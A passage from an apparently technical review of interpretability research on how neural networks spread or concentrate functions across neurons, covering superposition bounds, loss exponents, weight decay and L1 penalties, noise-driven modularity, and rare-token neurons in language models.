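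The proof counts possible tasks. Suppose one architecture can compute any ordered list of $N$ ANDs, given suitable weights. The same $N$ ANDs can be listed in $N!$ orders, and each order needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least $\log_2 N!$ bits, or about $N\log_2 N$. A layer with $m$ inputs and $m$ neurons has $m^2$ weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the number of layers is fixed, $m^2$ must grow at least as fast as $N\log N$.

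This limit applies to an architecture that can be set to any task in a large family. It holds even if only two inputs are ever active and the network may be wrong on a fixed share, below half, of the relevant inputs. It is weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter, and it doesn't limit a single specialized function. Hänni and colleagues can use fewer neurons because their layer always computes the same thing, all pairs.

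The bound still allows $m$ neurons to compute up to about $m^2/\log m$ features, far more than $m$, so the gap doesn't force a network to give each function its own neuron. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to the limit, using about $\sqrt N\log N$ neurons for $N$ features.

In Adler and Shavit's construction, the structure of the task determines which neurons work together. If an input affects few outputs, the network sends it and the input it is paired with to a set of neurons assigned to their shared output. If an input affects many outputs, it gets its own set of neurons, which all those outputs can reuse. These sets overlap. Adler and Shavit report that later work with Dan Alistarh examined small networks trained by gradient descent and found the sets assigned to outputs there.

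### What training finds for ANDs

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, typically with 100 inputs, three of them active, and 1,000 neurons. Training produced a denser solution than the one Hänni and colleagues designed. Every neuron was connected to every input by one of two weights (about 0.1 or −0.25), and every neuron contributed to every AND. This happened even with 4,950 neurons, enough for each AND to have its own.

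Newgas argues that dense connections make each neuron noisier but give the readout many more neurons to average, which lowers the total error when few inputs are active. The argument compares growth rates, so it is weak evidence about networks this small. With natural logarithms, the formula for the "sparse" construction, $q=\log^2 n/\sqrt m$, gives $q=0.67$ for 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, which isn't sparse. Training also included weight decay, which Newgas expects to favour spreading. When Newgas froze the first layer at random weights, the readout learned a similar pattern, so much of the spreading may not require any learning in the neurons themselves.

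### 100 functions and 50 neurons

A simpler task led to a dispute about whether a trained network was computing in superposition. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to test a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms. The network had to output $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 rarely active inputs between −1 and 1. A residual connection passed $x_i$ to the output, leaving the 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLUs.

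Braun and colleagues compared the network with a baseline that assigns one neuron to each of 50 functions and ignores the other 50. The average square of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for an active input is 1/6, so the baseline's loss per feature is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network had a lower loss. They suspected that its solution might depend less on activation sparsity than computation in superposition should, so they called it *compressed computation* instead.

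In fact, no network with 50 neurons and no biases can beat this baseline on the ReLUs alone if only one input is active at a time. Let column $i$ of a matrix $A$ be the output when only feature $i$ is active, with value 1. Every column is a combination of the same 50 lists of output weights, so $A$ has rank at most 50. A perfect network would have $A=I$, the $100\times100$ identity matrix, and the standard result on low-rank approximation gives

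$$\|I-A\|^2\ \ge\ 100-50 = 50 .$$

The baseline reaches exactly 50. Sharing neurons can equal it but can't do better.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found where the advantage came from. The network stored its 100 inputs along fixed random directions $W_E$ in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. These directions weren't quite at right angles, so each $x_i$ reached the output with a little of the other inputs mixed in. The neurons had to correct for this, and their real target was

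$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx,\qquad M=I-W_E^\top W_E .$$

When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the advantage disappeared. A network that they had trained with mixing returned to the baseline's loss as soon as they continued training without it. With random mixing matrices, the advantage peaked when the entries of $M$ had a typical size of about 0.03. Shi and colleagues point out that these are single training runs without error bars, but the rank limit also implies that there is no advantage at $M=0$.

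The limit also suggests why mixing helps. With 50 neurons, a network has to leave out about half of the directions in its target matrix. All directions are equally strong in $I$, but some are weaker in $I+M$, so leaving out the weakest adds less error. Bhagat and colleagues found that the neurons mostly read from and wrote to the strongest 50 directions. However, they did not fully explain the network, and a version they built by hand from $M$ beat the baseline by less than the trained one did.

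Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and changed the loss. Heimersheim co-wrote all three papers in the dispute. Their network was trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs with 50 neurons, with two inputs active on average. Trained on squared error, it learned only half of the functions. Trained on the fourth power of the error, it learned all 100 about equally well, and its fourth-power loss was about 1/28 of the baseline's.

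They measured how unevenly the error fell on different functions by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. This ratio is 1 when a network computes half of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest, and it was 0.999 under squared error. With exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, it was between 0.028 and 0.046, so every exponent above 2 that they tried, not just the fourth power, spread the error almost evenly.

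Under the fourth-power loss, each function used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. To test whether a function's set of neurons identifies it, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the activation values that one feature produced and placed them on another feature's neurons. In every pair they tested, the second feature then had the largest output. Which neurons a function gets seems largely arbitrary. When they replaced the learned sets with random sets of five neurons, spread evenly across the neurons and with little overlap, and set all the weights using three numbers, the loss was 1.12 times that of the trained network.

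### Why punishing large errors favours spreading

Suppose again that one of the 100 features is active, with value 1. If the network drops half of the features, each dropped feature causes a single error of 1 when it is active, so the average loss per feature is 0.5 whatever exponent the loss uses. If all 100 share the 50 neurons evenly, the arrangement with the lowest squared error outputs half of the true value, which gives a squared error of 1/4. It also leaks into the other 99 outputs, whose squared errors add up to another 1/4. The total is $1/4+1/4=0.5$, the same as for dropping half.

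Raising the errors to the fourth power breaks the tie. The active feature's own error now counts as 1/16. The leakage consists of 99 errors of about 0.05 each, whose fourth powers add up to only 0.0006. With leakage this cheap, the network can make all its outputs larger, and the best compromise is about 0.82 of the true value:

| Arrangement | Squared error | Fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|
| Serve half of the features, drop half | 0.50 | 0.50 |
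| Share evenly, output 0.5 of the true value | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| Share evenly, output 0.82 of the true value | 0.71 | 0.006 |

The network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained output 0.81 of the true value on average, very close to this estimate. But the table overstates the benefit of sharing, giving a factor of almost 90 when they measured 28. The table assumes that leakage is perfectly even and that features are never active together.

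This also helps explain why the storage models shared dimensions under squared error, since the ReLU on their outputs removed negative leakage. The 50-neuron network has a linear readout, so all of its leakage adds to the loss, and sharing gains nothing, just as in the storage model without its ReLU. Much of the apparent difference between storing and computing may therefore come from whether something filters out small errors after the readout. Newgas's networks also had a linear readout and a loss based on squared error, but Newgas weighted the loss so that pairs with zero, one and two active members each made up a third of it. The many pairs whose AND is false therefore counted only twice as much in total as the few whose AND is true, which also reduced the penalty for leakage.

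Separate experiments also support an effect of the exponent. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trained 400 small networks across four widths, two ratios of features to neurons and two levels of activation sparsity. They scored how evenly the features shared the available dimensions, with 1 meaning a perfectly even split. The score was 1.0002 under the fourth-power loss and between 18.6 and 32.3 under squared error. A random arrangement also scores almost exactly 1, so an even split does not by itself show that the network has learned an efficient code.

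Other losses can also favour sharing. Gibson (2026), in *neural networks learn bloom filters*, trained a small network to give equal probability to each of a few tokens in its input and none to the rest of a large vocabulary. The network assigned each token a sparse, seemingly random set of neurons, and the sets overlapped. Gibson used the KL divergence as the loss, which grows without limit as the probability of a correct token approaches zero, so ignoring half of the vocabulary would have made the loss very large. Language models usually train on cross-entropy, which differs from this divergence only by a constant. But dropping an internal function may raise a language model's loss much less than ruling out a correct token would, because other parts of the model can still give that token some probability.

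## Do weight decay and other penalties concentrate functions or spread them?

Most training rules penalize the size of the weights as well as the prediction error. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights at each step, has nearly the same effect as adding the sum of the squared weights to the loss (an L2 penalty). An L1 penalty adds the sum of their absolute values instead. With either one, some arrangements of the weights incur a smaller penalty than others that produce the same outputs.

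### The cost of splitting a function

Suppose a function has to supply one unit of effect, and the network can divide the work equally among $k$ parallel chains. Each chain is a series of $L$ weights that multiply together. A path through one hidden neuron has $L=2$, with one weight into the neuron and one out of it. Each chain supplies $1/k$, and it does so most cheaply if all its weights have the same size, $(1/k)^{1/L}$. The total squared penalty is then

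$$k\cdot L\cdot\big(k^{-1/L}\big)^2=L\,k^{1-2/L}.$$

For single weights ($L=1$), the penalty falls as $1/k$, which favours spreading. For $L=2$ it doesn't depend on $k$, and for $L=3$ it grows with $k$, which favours concentration. If each weight is raised to the power $\gamma$ instead of squared, the penalty is $L\,k^{1-\gamma/L}$, or $k^{1-\gamma}$ for single weights. For single weights, an L1 penalty ($\gamma=1$) therefore favours neither spreading nor concentration, and an L0.5 penalty ($\gamma=0.5$) favours using few weights.

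| Penalty and chain length | 1 chain | 10 chains | 50 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, $L=1$ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Squared, $L=2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Squared, $L=3$ | 3 | 6.5 | 11.1 |
| L1, $L=1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L0.5, $L=1$ | 1 | 3.2 | 7.1 |

Newgas expected weight decay to favour spreading in networks that compute ANDs. The formula supports this if the first layer is frozen, because each path then has only one trainable weight. If both layers are trained, the formula predicts no preference for spreading or concentrating.

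An L1 penalty is neutral between concentrating and spreading a function only when the neurons are exact copies, and small differences between them are enough for it to concentrate the function. Suppose two weights can each produce the required effect, but the first has an input that is 5% stronger. The L1 penalty is smallest when the first weight produces the whole effect and the second is zero, whereas a squared penalty is smallest when both weights are kept and the first is 5% larger than the second.

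The calculation does not account for the weights that chains share in a real network, where one incoming weight feeds every path that leaves its neuron. Training may also never reach the arrangement with the lowest penalty, and when the penalty is strong, dropping the function altogether can give a lower total loss than keeping it. The formula counts only the copies of one function, so it does not measure whether a neuron also serves other functions.

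Suppose a linear network copies two features into two neurons and reads them out again. This takes four weights of size 1 if each neuron carries one feature, or eight weights of size 0.71 if the feature directions are rotated by 45°, as in the earlier example. The squared weights add up to 4 in both cases, but the absolute values add up to 4 in the first case and 5.7 in the second. A squared penalty is therefore the same for both arrangements, while an L1 penalty is lower when each neuron carries one feature.

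### Weight decay and the rank of products

Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, proved a general result behind the squared-penalty formula. They replaced each weight $w$ of a network with a product of $D$ factors $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_D$ and put an ordinary L2 penalty on the factors. At every local minimum of the penalized loss, the factors of a given weight all have the same absolute size, so that

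$$\frac1D\sum_{d=1}^{D}\omega_d^2=|w|^{2/D}.$$

The factored network has the same local and global minima as the original network with a penalty of exponent $2/D$, where $D$ is the number of factors. Two factors give an L1 penalty, and four give L0.5.

Training doesn't always find the sparse solutions that such a penalty favours. When Kolb and colleagues used four factors per weight and too small a learning rate, the resulting network was not sparse. It still generalized as well as one trained with a large learning rate, which had 99.4% of its weights at zero. With a plain L1 penalty, the slope jumps at zero, so under ordinary gradient descent the weights oscillate around zero instead of settling there.

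In an ordinary network, the weights that multiply each other belong to whole matrices. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, studied attention heads, which multiply matrices in pairs. One pair determines which positions a head attends to, and another determines what it copies from them. For a product $W=AB^\top$, they proved that at any point where training can come to rest,

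$$\tfrac12\big(\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2\big)=\sum_i s_i .$$

The $s_i$ are the singular values of $W$, which measure how strongly it acts along each of its separate directions. An L2 penalty on the two matrices is therefore an L1 penalty on the singular values. If the matrices stay bounded, the difference between the two sides shrinks exponentially during training, so the effect begins long before training ends.

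In a two-layer linear network with enough hidden neurons, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ subtracts $\lambda$ from every singular value and removes those smaller than $\lambda$. If the singular values that best fit the data are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and $\lambda=0.3$, the network learns 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. In a single matrix, the same penalty would divide every singular value by 1.3 and remove none.

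When Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models and vision transformers, weight decay substantially lowered the rank (the number of directions in use) of both products. They saw signs of the same effect in the published weights of Llama 2, an open language model. The lower rank sometimes harmed language modelling, and setting the weight decay of the attention layers separately from the rest helped.

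A low-rank function can still be spread across many neurons. A matrix product that acts along a single direction can involve every coordinate of both matrices, and because rotation doesn't change the squared penalty, the penalty doesn't favor directions that line up with an axis. A ReLU between the matrices changes this only partly. Each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights still multiply, so weight decay acts like an L1 penalty on the neuron's overall contribution and can drive the weights of weak neurons to zero. The group lasso is designed to do this and is often used before pruning. But weight decay doesn't directly push the remaining neurons to serve one function each.

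### Weight decay and rare features

When dimensions are scarce, weight decay can also determine which features a network represents at all. Liu, Liu and Gore, in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues on 1,000 features with between 10 and 100 dimensions. The $i$-th most common feature was active with a probability proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, and on average one feature was active per input. Besides the usual gradient step, each update changed the direction $W_i$ of every feature by a rule with an adjustable decay $\gamma$:

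$$W_i\leftarrow\begin{cases}W_i-\eta\gamma W_i & \text{if }\gamma\ge 0,\\[2pt] W_i-\eta\gamma W_i\big(1/\|W_i\|-1\big) & \text{if }\gamma<0.\end{cases}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Positive decay shrinks every direction. Negative decay lengthens directions shorter than 1 and shortens longer ones.

They counted a feature as represented if its direction was longer than one half, and measured the fraction represented:

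$$\phi_{1/2}=\frac{\big|\{i:\|W_i\|>1/2\}\big|}{n}.$$

With negative or very low decay, this fraction was close to 1, so nearly all 1,000 features shared the available dimensions. With high decay it fell to about $m/n$, so the network represented only about as many features as it had dimensions, mostly the most frequent ones. This happened whether the features were equally frequent or very unequal. The result for negative decay is partly built in, since the rule pulls every length toward 1, but frequency does not appear in the rule for positive decay.

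A simplified case shows why rare features disappear. Suppose feature $i$ has a dimension to itself and is active with probability $p_i$, with a value between 0 and 2. The same weights store the feature and read it out, so the network outputs $u=\|W_i\|^2$ times the true value. With an ordinary L2 penalty of strength $\lambda$, the feature's total cost is

$$\tfrac43\,p_i\,(1-u)^2+\lambda u,$$

and the best choice is $u=1-3\lambda/(8p_i)$, or zero if $p_i$ is below $3\lambda/8$. The benefit of representing a feature is proportional to its frequency, while the penalty is the same for all features. Because the weights act twice, the squared penalty behaves like an L1 penalty on $u$ and can remove a feature completely. (The exact threshold doesn't carry over to the experiments, which used the Adam optimizer and applied the decay separately from the gradient.)

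In Liu, Liu and Gore's experiments, networks came closest to the ideal of representing $m$ features with one dimension each when weight decay was about 0.5. With decay near 1, networks could represent fewer features than they had dimensions. Among networks of the same width, those whose features shared dimensions more had lower loss. Under high decay, nearly all of the loss came from features the network did not represent.

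Weight decay in this model removes rare features rather than localizing them. The frequent features that remain have directions roughly perpendicular to each other, but, as in the original toy model, these directions need not line up with single neurons.

It's uncertain how much of this applies to language models. Liu, Liu and Gore treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined the output matrices of four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia). Every token had a direction of substantial length, although the vocabularies are much larger than the number of dimensions, so the models share dimensions heavily even without negative decay. In the largest toy models, a decay of 0.1 was enough to prevent heavy sharing. Kobayashi and colleagues list the same value for GPT-3 and Llama 2, but the effect of a given value depends on the rest of the training set-up. Liu, Liu and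 Gore suggest that the cross-entropy loss may explain the difference. A language model has to assign low probability to tokens that are wrong in a given context, and it can do so by giving even unimportant tokens directions that overlap negatively with others.

### Five rules in one network

In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) studied networks with much more room than the toy model, which had to leave features out. For every pair of seven-bit numbers $a$ and $b$, each network had to perform all five tasks, giving the last seven bits of $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ in separate blocks of outputs. They trained 30 networks for each condition, each with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU neurons and 194,700 weights in total.

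The component here is the single weight. Shi, Ouyang and Qian set each weight to zero in turn and measured how much the output for each rule changed. For each rule they selected the top quarter of the weights in every matrix, leaving out any with a score near zero. They then calculated how selective each weight was. If $p_r$ is the share of a weight's importance that belongs to rule $r$, its selectivity is

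$$z=\frac{\sum_r p_r^2-1/5}{1-1/5}.$$

A weight that matters equally to all five rules scores 0, one that matters equally to only two rules scores 0.375, and one that matters to a single rule scores 1. The score $M$ for a whole matrix is the importance-weighted average of $z$.

Without a penalty, the median selectivity $M$ was 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 in the first, second and third hidden-layer matrices. A weak L1 penalty raised it to 0.44 in the second and 0.48 in the third. A penalty five times as strong raised the third to 0.88, while the first stayed only weakly selective. Doubling that stronger penalty gave 0.87 in the third, so the effect had levelled off. Selectivity developed gradually during training. With the penalty that gave 0.88, the third matrix was at 0.52 after 1,000 passes through the training data and took 5,000 to reach its final value.

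Shi, Ouyang and Qian also tested whether the weights selected for one rule could perform it alone, by setting all other weights to zero. In networks trained with the stronger penalty, these small sets stayed close to the full network's accuracy on their own rule and did worse on the others. Without a penalty, the sets were larger and lost more accuracy. The study measures accuracy as the share of correct binary digits, so guessing would get about half right.

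A further test connected the sets in new ways without retraining. The set for addition computed $a+b$, and the set for multiplication multiplied the result by $a$, which reproduced the fifth rule, $a(a+b)$. At the two highest penalties, the connected sets did at least as well on that rule as the full network. This is good evidence that the sets perform reusable functions, although the reconstruction also worked without a penalty, using much larger sets.

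The form of the penalty mattered too. At the same nominal strength, L1 and L0.5 produced small sets that kept their function and were selective in the deeper layers, while L2 produced larger sets with lower accuracy and less selectivity. This agrees with the calculation for single weights, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because penalties of the same nominal strength don't push weights toward zero equally hard. For a weight of 0.05, the gradient per unit of strength is 1 under L1, 2.2 under L0.5 and 0.1 under L2. The study compared the three forms at only one strength, and a stronger L2 penalty might have closed some of the gap.

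The difference between layers has at least two possible explanations. Shi, Ouyang and Qian suggest that early layers compute features that several rules need, while later layers turn these features into quantities that a sparse penalty can assign to separate rules. Their mathematical argument applies to a linear approximation around a trained network, not to the whole of training. The design may also contribute, because each rule has its own outputs, and the weights closest to those outputs are the least likely to be shared between rules.

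### Raising the importance of one rule

Shi, Ouyang and Qian trained networks with an L1 penalty, multiplied one rule's loss by five, and compared the results with networks that weighted all rules equally, again with 30 networks for each condition. If importance led a network to isolate a function, the increased loss should have made that rule's weights more selective.

| Rule with five times the weight | Its own accuracy | Accuracy on the other rules |
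|---|---|---|
| $a+b$ | Fell | Fell |
| $ab$ | Rose | Rose on all four |
| $a^2$ | Rose | Fell on average |
| $b^2$ | Rose | Fell on average |
| $a(a+b)$ | Rose | Rose on all four |

With only one rule's weights kept, isolation is the relative accuracy on that rule minus the average relative accuracy on the other four. Emphasizing $ab$ or $a(a+b)$ gave margins of about 0.16 to 0.19 for all five sets of weights, not just the emphasized rule's. Emphasizing $a^2$ or $b^2$ gave much smaller margins, even though these were the cases in which the emphasized rule gained at the expense of others.

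Rules whose accuracy improved more also tended to have larger sets of weights. The correlation was 0.78 across 150 pairs of runs, although the pairs were not independent because they shared control networks. A fivefold increase in importance therefore did not reliably isolate a rule.

Giving one of the five rules five times the weight changed the balance between rules, but it also raised their total weight from 5 to 9, which weakened the penalty relative to the combined loss. That alone could enlarge the sets. Importance had a stronger effect in the toy models that store features, but those features competed for a few dimensions, whereas each layer here had 300 neurons for five related rules.

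### Noise inside the network

Random noise in the neurons can act as a penalty too. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons on a task with four independent parts, in which each output is a nonlinear function of one input. They added noise to each neuron's activity $h_j$ with a variance proportional to $|h_j|^\alpha$. For noise of size $\sigma$ in a single hidden layer, the expected extra squared error is

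$$\Delta L=\sigma^2\sum_{i,j}W_{ij}^2\,|h_j|^{\alpha},$$

where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ to output $i$.

If $\alpha=0$, the noise doesn't depend on activity, and the formula reduces to an L2 penalty on the outgoing weights. This is the $L=1$ case of the chain calculation, in which spreading incurs the smallest penalty because averaging many noisy neurons cancels much of the noise. Qian and colleagues found no separate modules with this kind of noise. With $\alpha=1$ (as in Poisson noise, a rough model of how biological neurons fire) or $\alpha=2$, the network divided into four modules, one for each input. But in a linear network trained to copy its inputs, noise with $\alpha=2$ produced no modules.

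The rotated pair of neurons helps explain these results. In a linear network with $\alpha=2$, the total error from noise is the same for the tidy and rotated arrangements. With $\alpha=1$ and a single active feature of value 1, the total is $\sigma^2$ for the tidy arrangement and $1.41\sigma^2$ for the rotated one, because the rotated arrangement makes both neurons active. If both features have the value 1, the order reverses, and the totals are $2\sigma^2$ for the tidy arrangement and $1.41\sigma^2$ for the rotated one. Activation sparsity can therefore determine whether such noise favours separation. Qian and colleagues did find modules in a linear network with $\alpha=1$ trained on inputs with a single active feature.

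They then replaced the noise with a penalty of the same form, the squared outgoing weights multiplied by the neuron's activity. This also produced modules in ReLU networks, but much less clearly in networks with sigmoid or tanh neurons, whose outputs level off. If the task required mixing two inputs, the network mixed them in a single layer and kept the channels separate everywhere else.

Activity-dependent noise favours modules that are selective but redundant rather than compact. In a linear network with one hidden layer, every neuron stayed active, and each module used all the neurons in its group. An L1 penalty favours compactness, and on the same task it gave sparse wiring that did not divide into modules.

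Stronger noise made the modules clearer but also raised the test error. The training data needed before modules appeared grew exponentially with the number of independent inputs, so this penalty alone probably could not separate the functions of a large model.

### Wiring costs

A penalty can also depend on where neurons are. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, gave each neuron a position and made long connections more expensive than short ones. Their networks controlled an agent that moved through a small grid toward a goal, in some versions while avoiding obstacles. The total cost of the weights was

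$$L_{cc}=\lambda\sum\log\big((d_{ij}-0.95)\,|w_{ij}|+1\big),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two neurons, from 1 for neurons directly opposite each other to 1.41 for those farthest apart. Every few steps, training also swapped the positions of strongly connected neurons if this lowered the cost.

The logarithmic penalty favours few connections even without the distances. The penalty would be $\log 2=0.69$ for one weight of size 1 and 0.81 for two weights of size 0.5. At the same level of performance, the logarithmic penalty separated modules better than an L1 penalty did. Distance and swapping also increased the separation, but they mattered less as the penalty grew stronger.

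The networks developed a module for each axis of movement. As in the five-rule networks, the later layers separated first, and the first layer continued to share features. To check what the modules did, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle set all the weights in one module to −50, which effectively disabled it. In one network this reduced movement up and down by 95%. In a network with a weaker penalty, disabling one module reduced movement along its axis by 91%, but disabling the other reduced movement along its axis by only 42%.

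By the time modules emerged, the networks had 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters than those trained without the penalty. Their success rate had fallen by about 12% in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in a third task, where the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys. As the penalty increased, the networks in the obstacle tasks relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles, until they used only the goal. The penalty therefore separated the main functions, but it also removed a less valuable one when it was strong enough.

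### Reconciling the two main studies

Liu, Liu and Gore found that weight decay stops features from sharing dimensions. Shi, Ouyang and Qian found that an L2 penalty, which is nearly the same as weight decay, separated functions less well than L1. These results are compatible because the studies measured different kinds of separation. In Liu, Liu and Gore's toy model, a feature is separate if its direction is at right angles to the others, which remains true however the hidden layer is rotated. In Shi, Ouyang and Qian's five-rule network, a function is separate if individual weights serve only that function, and a rotation would undo this. Weight decay can reduce the number of directions in use, but rotating the hidden layer doesn't change its penalty, whereas it does change the L1 penalty.

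The networks also differed in how much dropping a feature or rule would raise the loss. In the toy model with 1,000 features and $\alpha=1$, the rarest feature is active on about one input in 7,500, so dropping it adds less than 0.0002 to the loss. In the five-rule network, every rule contributes a fifth of the loss on every input. A strong penalty therefore favors rearranging the weights in the five-rule network and leaving out the rare features in the toy model.

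Neither study combined a sparse penalty with a rare task on which errors matter a lot. The product of such a task's frequency and importance determines how strongly the loss counteracts the penalty. If this product is too small, an L1 penalty will remove the function, just as weight decay does. If it is large enough, L1 should concentrate the function in fewer weights, but the fivefold weighting test gives little reason to expect those weights to serve only that function.

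## Do rare features and facts end up in few components or many?

Most distinct words, names and facts in a large text collection occur only a few times. Two lines of reasoning lead to opposite predictions about whether a network should store them in few components or many.

The first is about limited capacity. Dropping a rare feature adds little to the loss, so a network with limited capacity should either leave it out, as the toy models did under strong weight decay, or store it in directions that overlap with many others. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, even the networks that kept nearly all their features tended to represent the more frequent ones with the longest directions, which overlapped less with one another. About $m^2/2$ features had these longer directions in a layer with $m$ dimensions, or 200 out of 1,000 when $m=20$.

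Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that the same happens to rare facts. The expected weight update from a fact is proportional to its frequency, and later updates from common text can overwrite it. Interference then mostly affects the rare facts that survive.

The second argument is that a general rule doesn't cover an isolated fact, so the network needs a correction that acts on one kind of input and leaves the rest alone. A neuron that activates only on that kind of input does this well. A rare fact also seldom occurs with any other particular feature, so it has little to share a computation with. But features that seldom occur together can also share a neuron with little interference, as in the toy models, so low co-occurrence doesn't clearly favour either prediction.

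### Networks learn rare tasks late

The effect of frequency on learning is clearest in an artificial task called multitask sparse parity. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave a network strings of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is on, and it selects one of 500 subtasks. Each subtask has its own fixed set of three bits among the last 100, and the network has to determine whether the number of ones among those three is odd or even. Subtask $i$ occurs with probability proportional to $i^{-1.4}$, so the most common subtask makes up about a third of the inputs and the rarest about one in 17,000.

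The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped suddenly, roughly in order of subtask frequency. Wider networks learned more of the subtasks. Averaging the loss across subtasks hides these sudden drops. In a related parity task, *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reports that the drop in the average was 22.6 times broader than the median drop for a single subtask. Frequency doesn't completely determine the order, since the random starting weights may also affect which subtasks a small network learns. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the speed of improvement also depends on optimizer settings.

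This supports the capacity argument on whether a network learns a rare function, but loss curves don't show which neurons perform it. The design of the task does give a reason to expect separate neurons. When control bit $i$ is on, a hidden neuron computes

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+v_i+b),$$

where $x$ holds the 100 task bits and $v_i$ is the weight from the control bit. The control bit only adds a constant. It can silence the neuron, but it can't change which task bits the neuron reads, so a neuron that serves two subtasks picks up irrelevant bits on both. Real skills are less separate than this. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) points out that the subtasks are independent, whereas many skills build on simpler ones. A rare skill that builds on common ones would probably reuse their components.

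### Word pairs and contexts

Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes to gather some of the first evidence from language models. They tested 21 compound terms, such as "social security", and found that the neurons that picked out a term typically also responded to many unrelated phrases. Word pairs are well suited to sharing neurons because only one pair can end at any given position, so two pairs that share a neuron are never present at the same time.

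Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to only one context, such as French text or Go code. These contexts occur together with many other features. French and a particular word pair are both rare in a mostly English collection, so rarity doesn't explain why French has its own neurons and the word pair doesn't.

### Neurons that matter for rare tokens

A more direct test compares rare and common tokens in the same model. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, took 25,088 tokens from a collection of web text and studied the last MLP layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models. They set each neuron $i$ in turn to its average activation $\bar n_i$, which changes the final hidden state from $x$ to

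$$\tilde x^{(i)}=x+(\bar n_i-n_i)\,w_i .$$

Here $n_i$ is the neuron's actual activation and $w_i$ its list of output weights. A neuron's influence is the average absolute change in the loss. They then ranked the neurons by influence and compared the ranking with a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic:

$$\log|\Delta L|\approx-\kappa\log(\text{rank})+\beta .$$

For common tokens, the ranking followed such a line. For rare tokens, about 1% of the neurons had more influence than the line predicts. Liu and colleagues call these rare-token neurons. *Emergent Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) found none above the line early in training, but their number grew gradually and eventually reached 1.7% of the layer's neurons in Pythia-410M.

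Influence on common tokens is also highly concentrated in a few neurons. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) gives $\kappa=1.84$ for common tokens, and if that line held for every neuron, the top ten would account for about nine tenths of the layer's summed influence. Rare tokens differ in having an extra group of neurons above the line, which does not mean that they depend on fewer neurons than common tokens do.

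There are too few of these neurons for each rare token to have its own. In Pythia-1B, 1% of the last layer is about 80 neurons, while the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, thousands of them rare. The neurons may instead do something general, such as raising or lowering the probability of all rare tokens together. Stolfo and colleagues, whose ablation method these studies use, had already found neurons that change tokens' scores according to their frequency. A model needs that adjustment at almost every position, so the function would be used often even though it concerns rare tokens.

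### Concentrated influence without a cluster

Liu and colleagues conclude that the rare-token neurons are coordinated but "distributed rather than clustered". In principle, this is compatible with influence being concentrated in a few neurons. Suppose 40 of 4,000 neurons each affect rare tokens ten times as much as a typical neuron does. The ranking by influence could be the same whether those 40 were all active on the same tokens or each on a different set. Influence is concentrated in both cases, but only in the first could the neurons be identified as a group from their activity.

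The evidence that rare-token neurons coordinate is fairly weak. Liu and colleagues needed 0.72 to 0.81 independent activity patterns per neuron to explain 95% of the variance in groups of rare-token neurons, and 0.82 to 0.90 in groups of random neurons. *Emergent Specialization* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.41 between the activations of rare-token neurons, but its appendix gives correlations of only 0.004 to 0.052. Cosine similarity doesn't subtract each neuron's average, so two neurons that are usually active can score high even if their activations don't rise and fall together. In GPT-2 Large, random neurons correlated with each other at least as strongly as rare-token neurons did.

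A bigger problem is that the test for clusters could miss a single module containing all the rare-token neurons. Liu and colleagues built a network in which the links between neurons measure how much their activity has in common, and calculated its modularity $Q$. Rare-token neurons scored higher than random groups in all five models (0.27 to 0.39, against 0.15 to 0.19), but the difference was statistically significant in only one. In Liu's separate analysis, which used correlations, the scores were about equal. Both analyses included only the rare-token neurons, so they tested whether the group splits into smaller modules. If the whole group formed one tight module, separate from the rest of the layer, $Q$ would be low.

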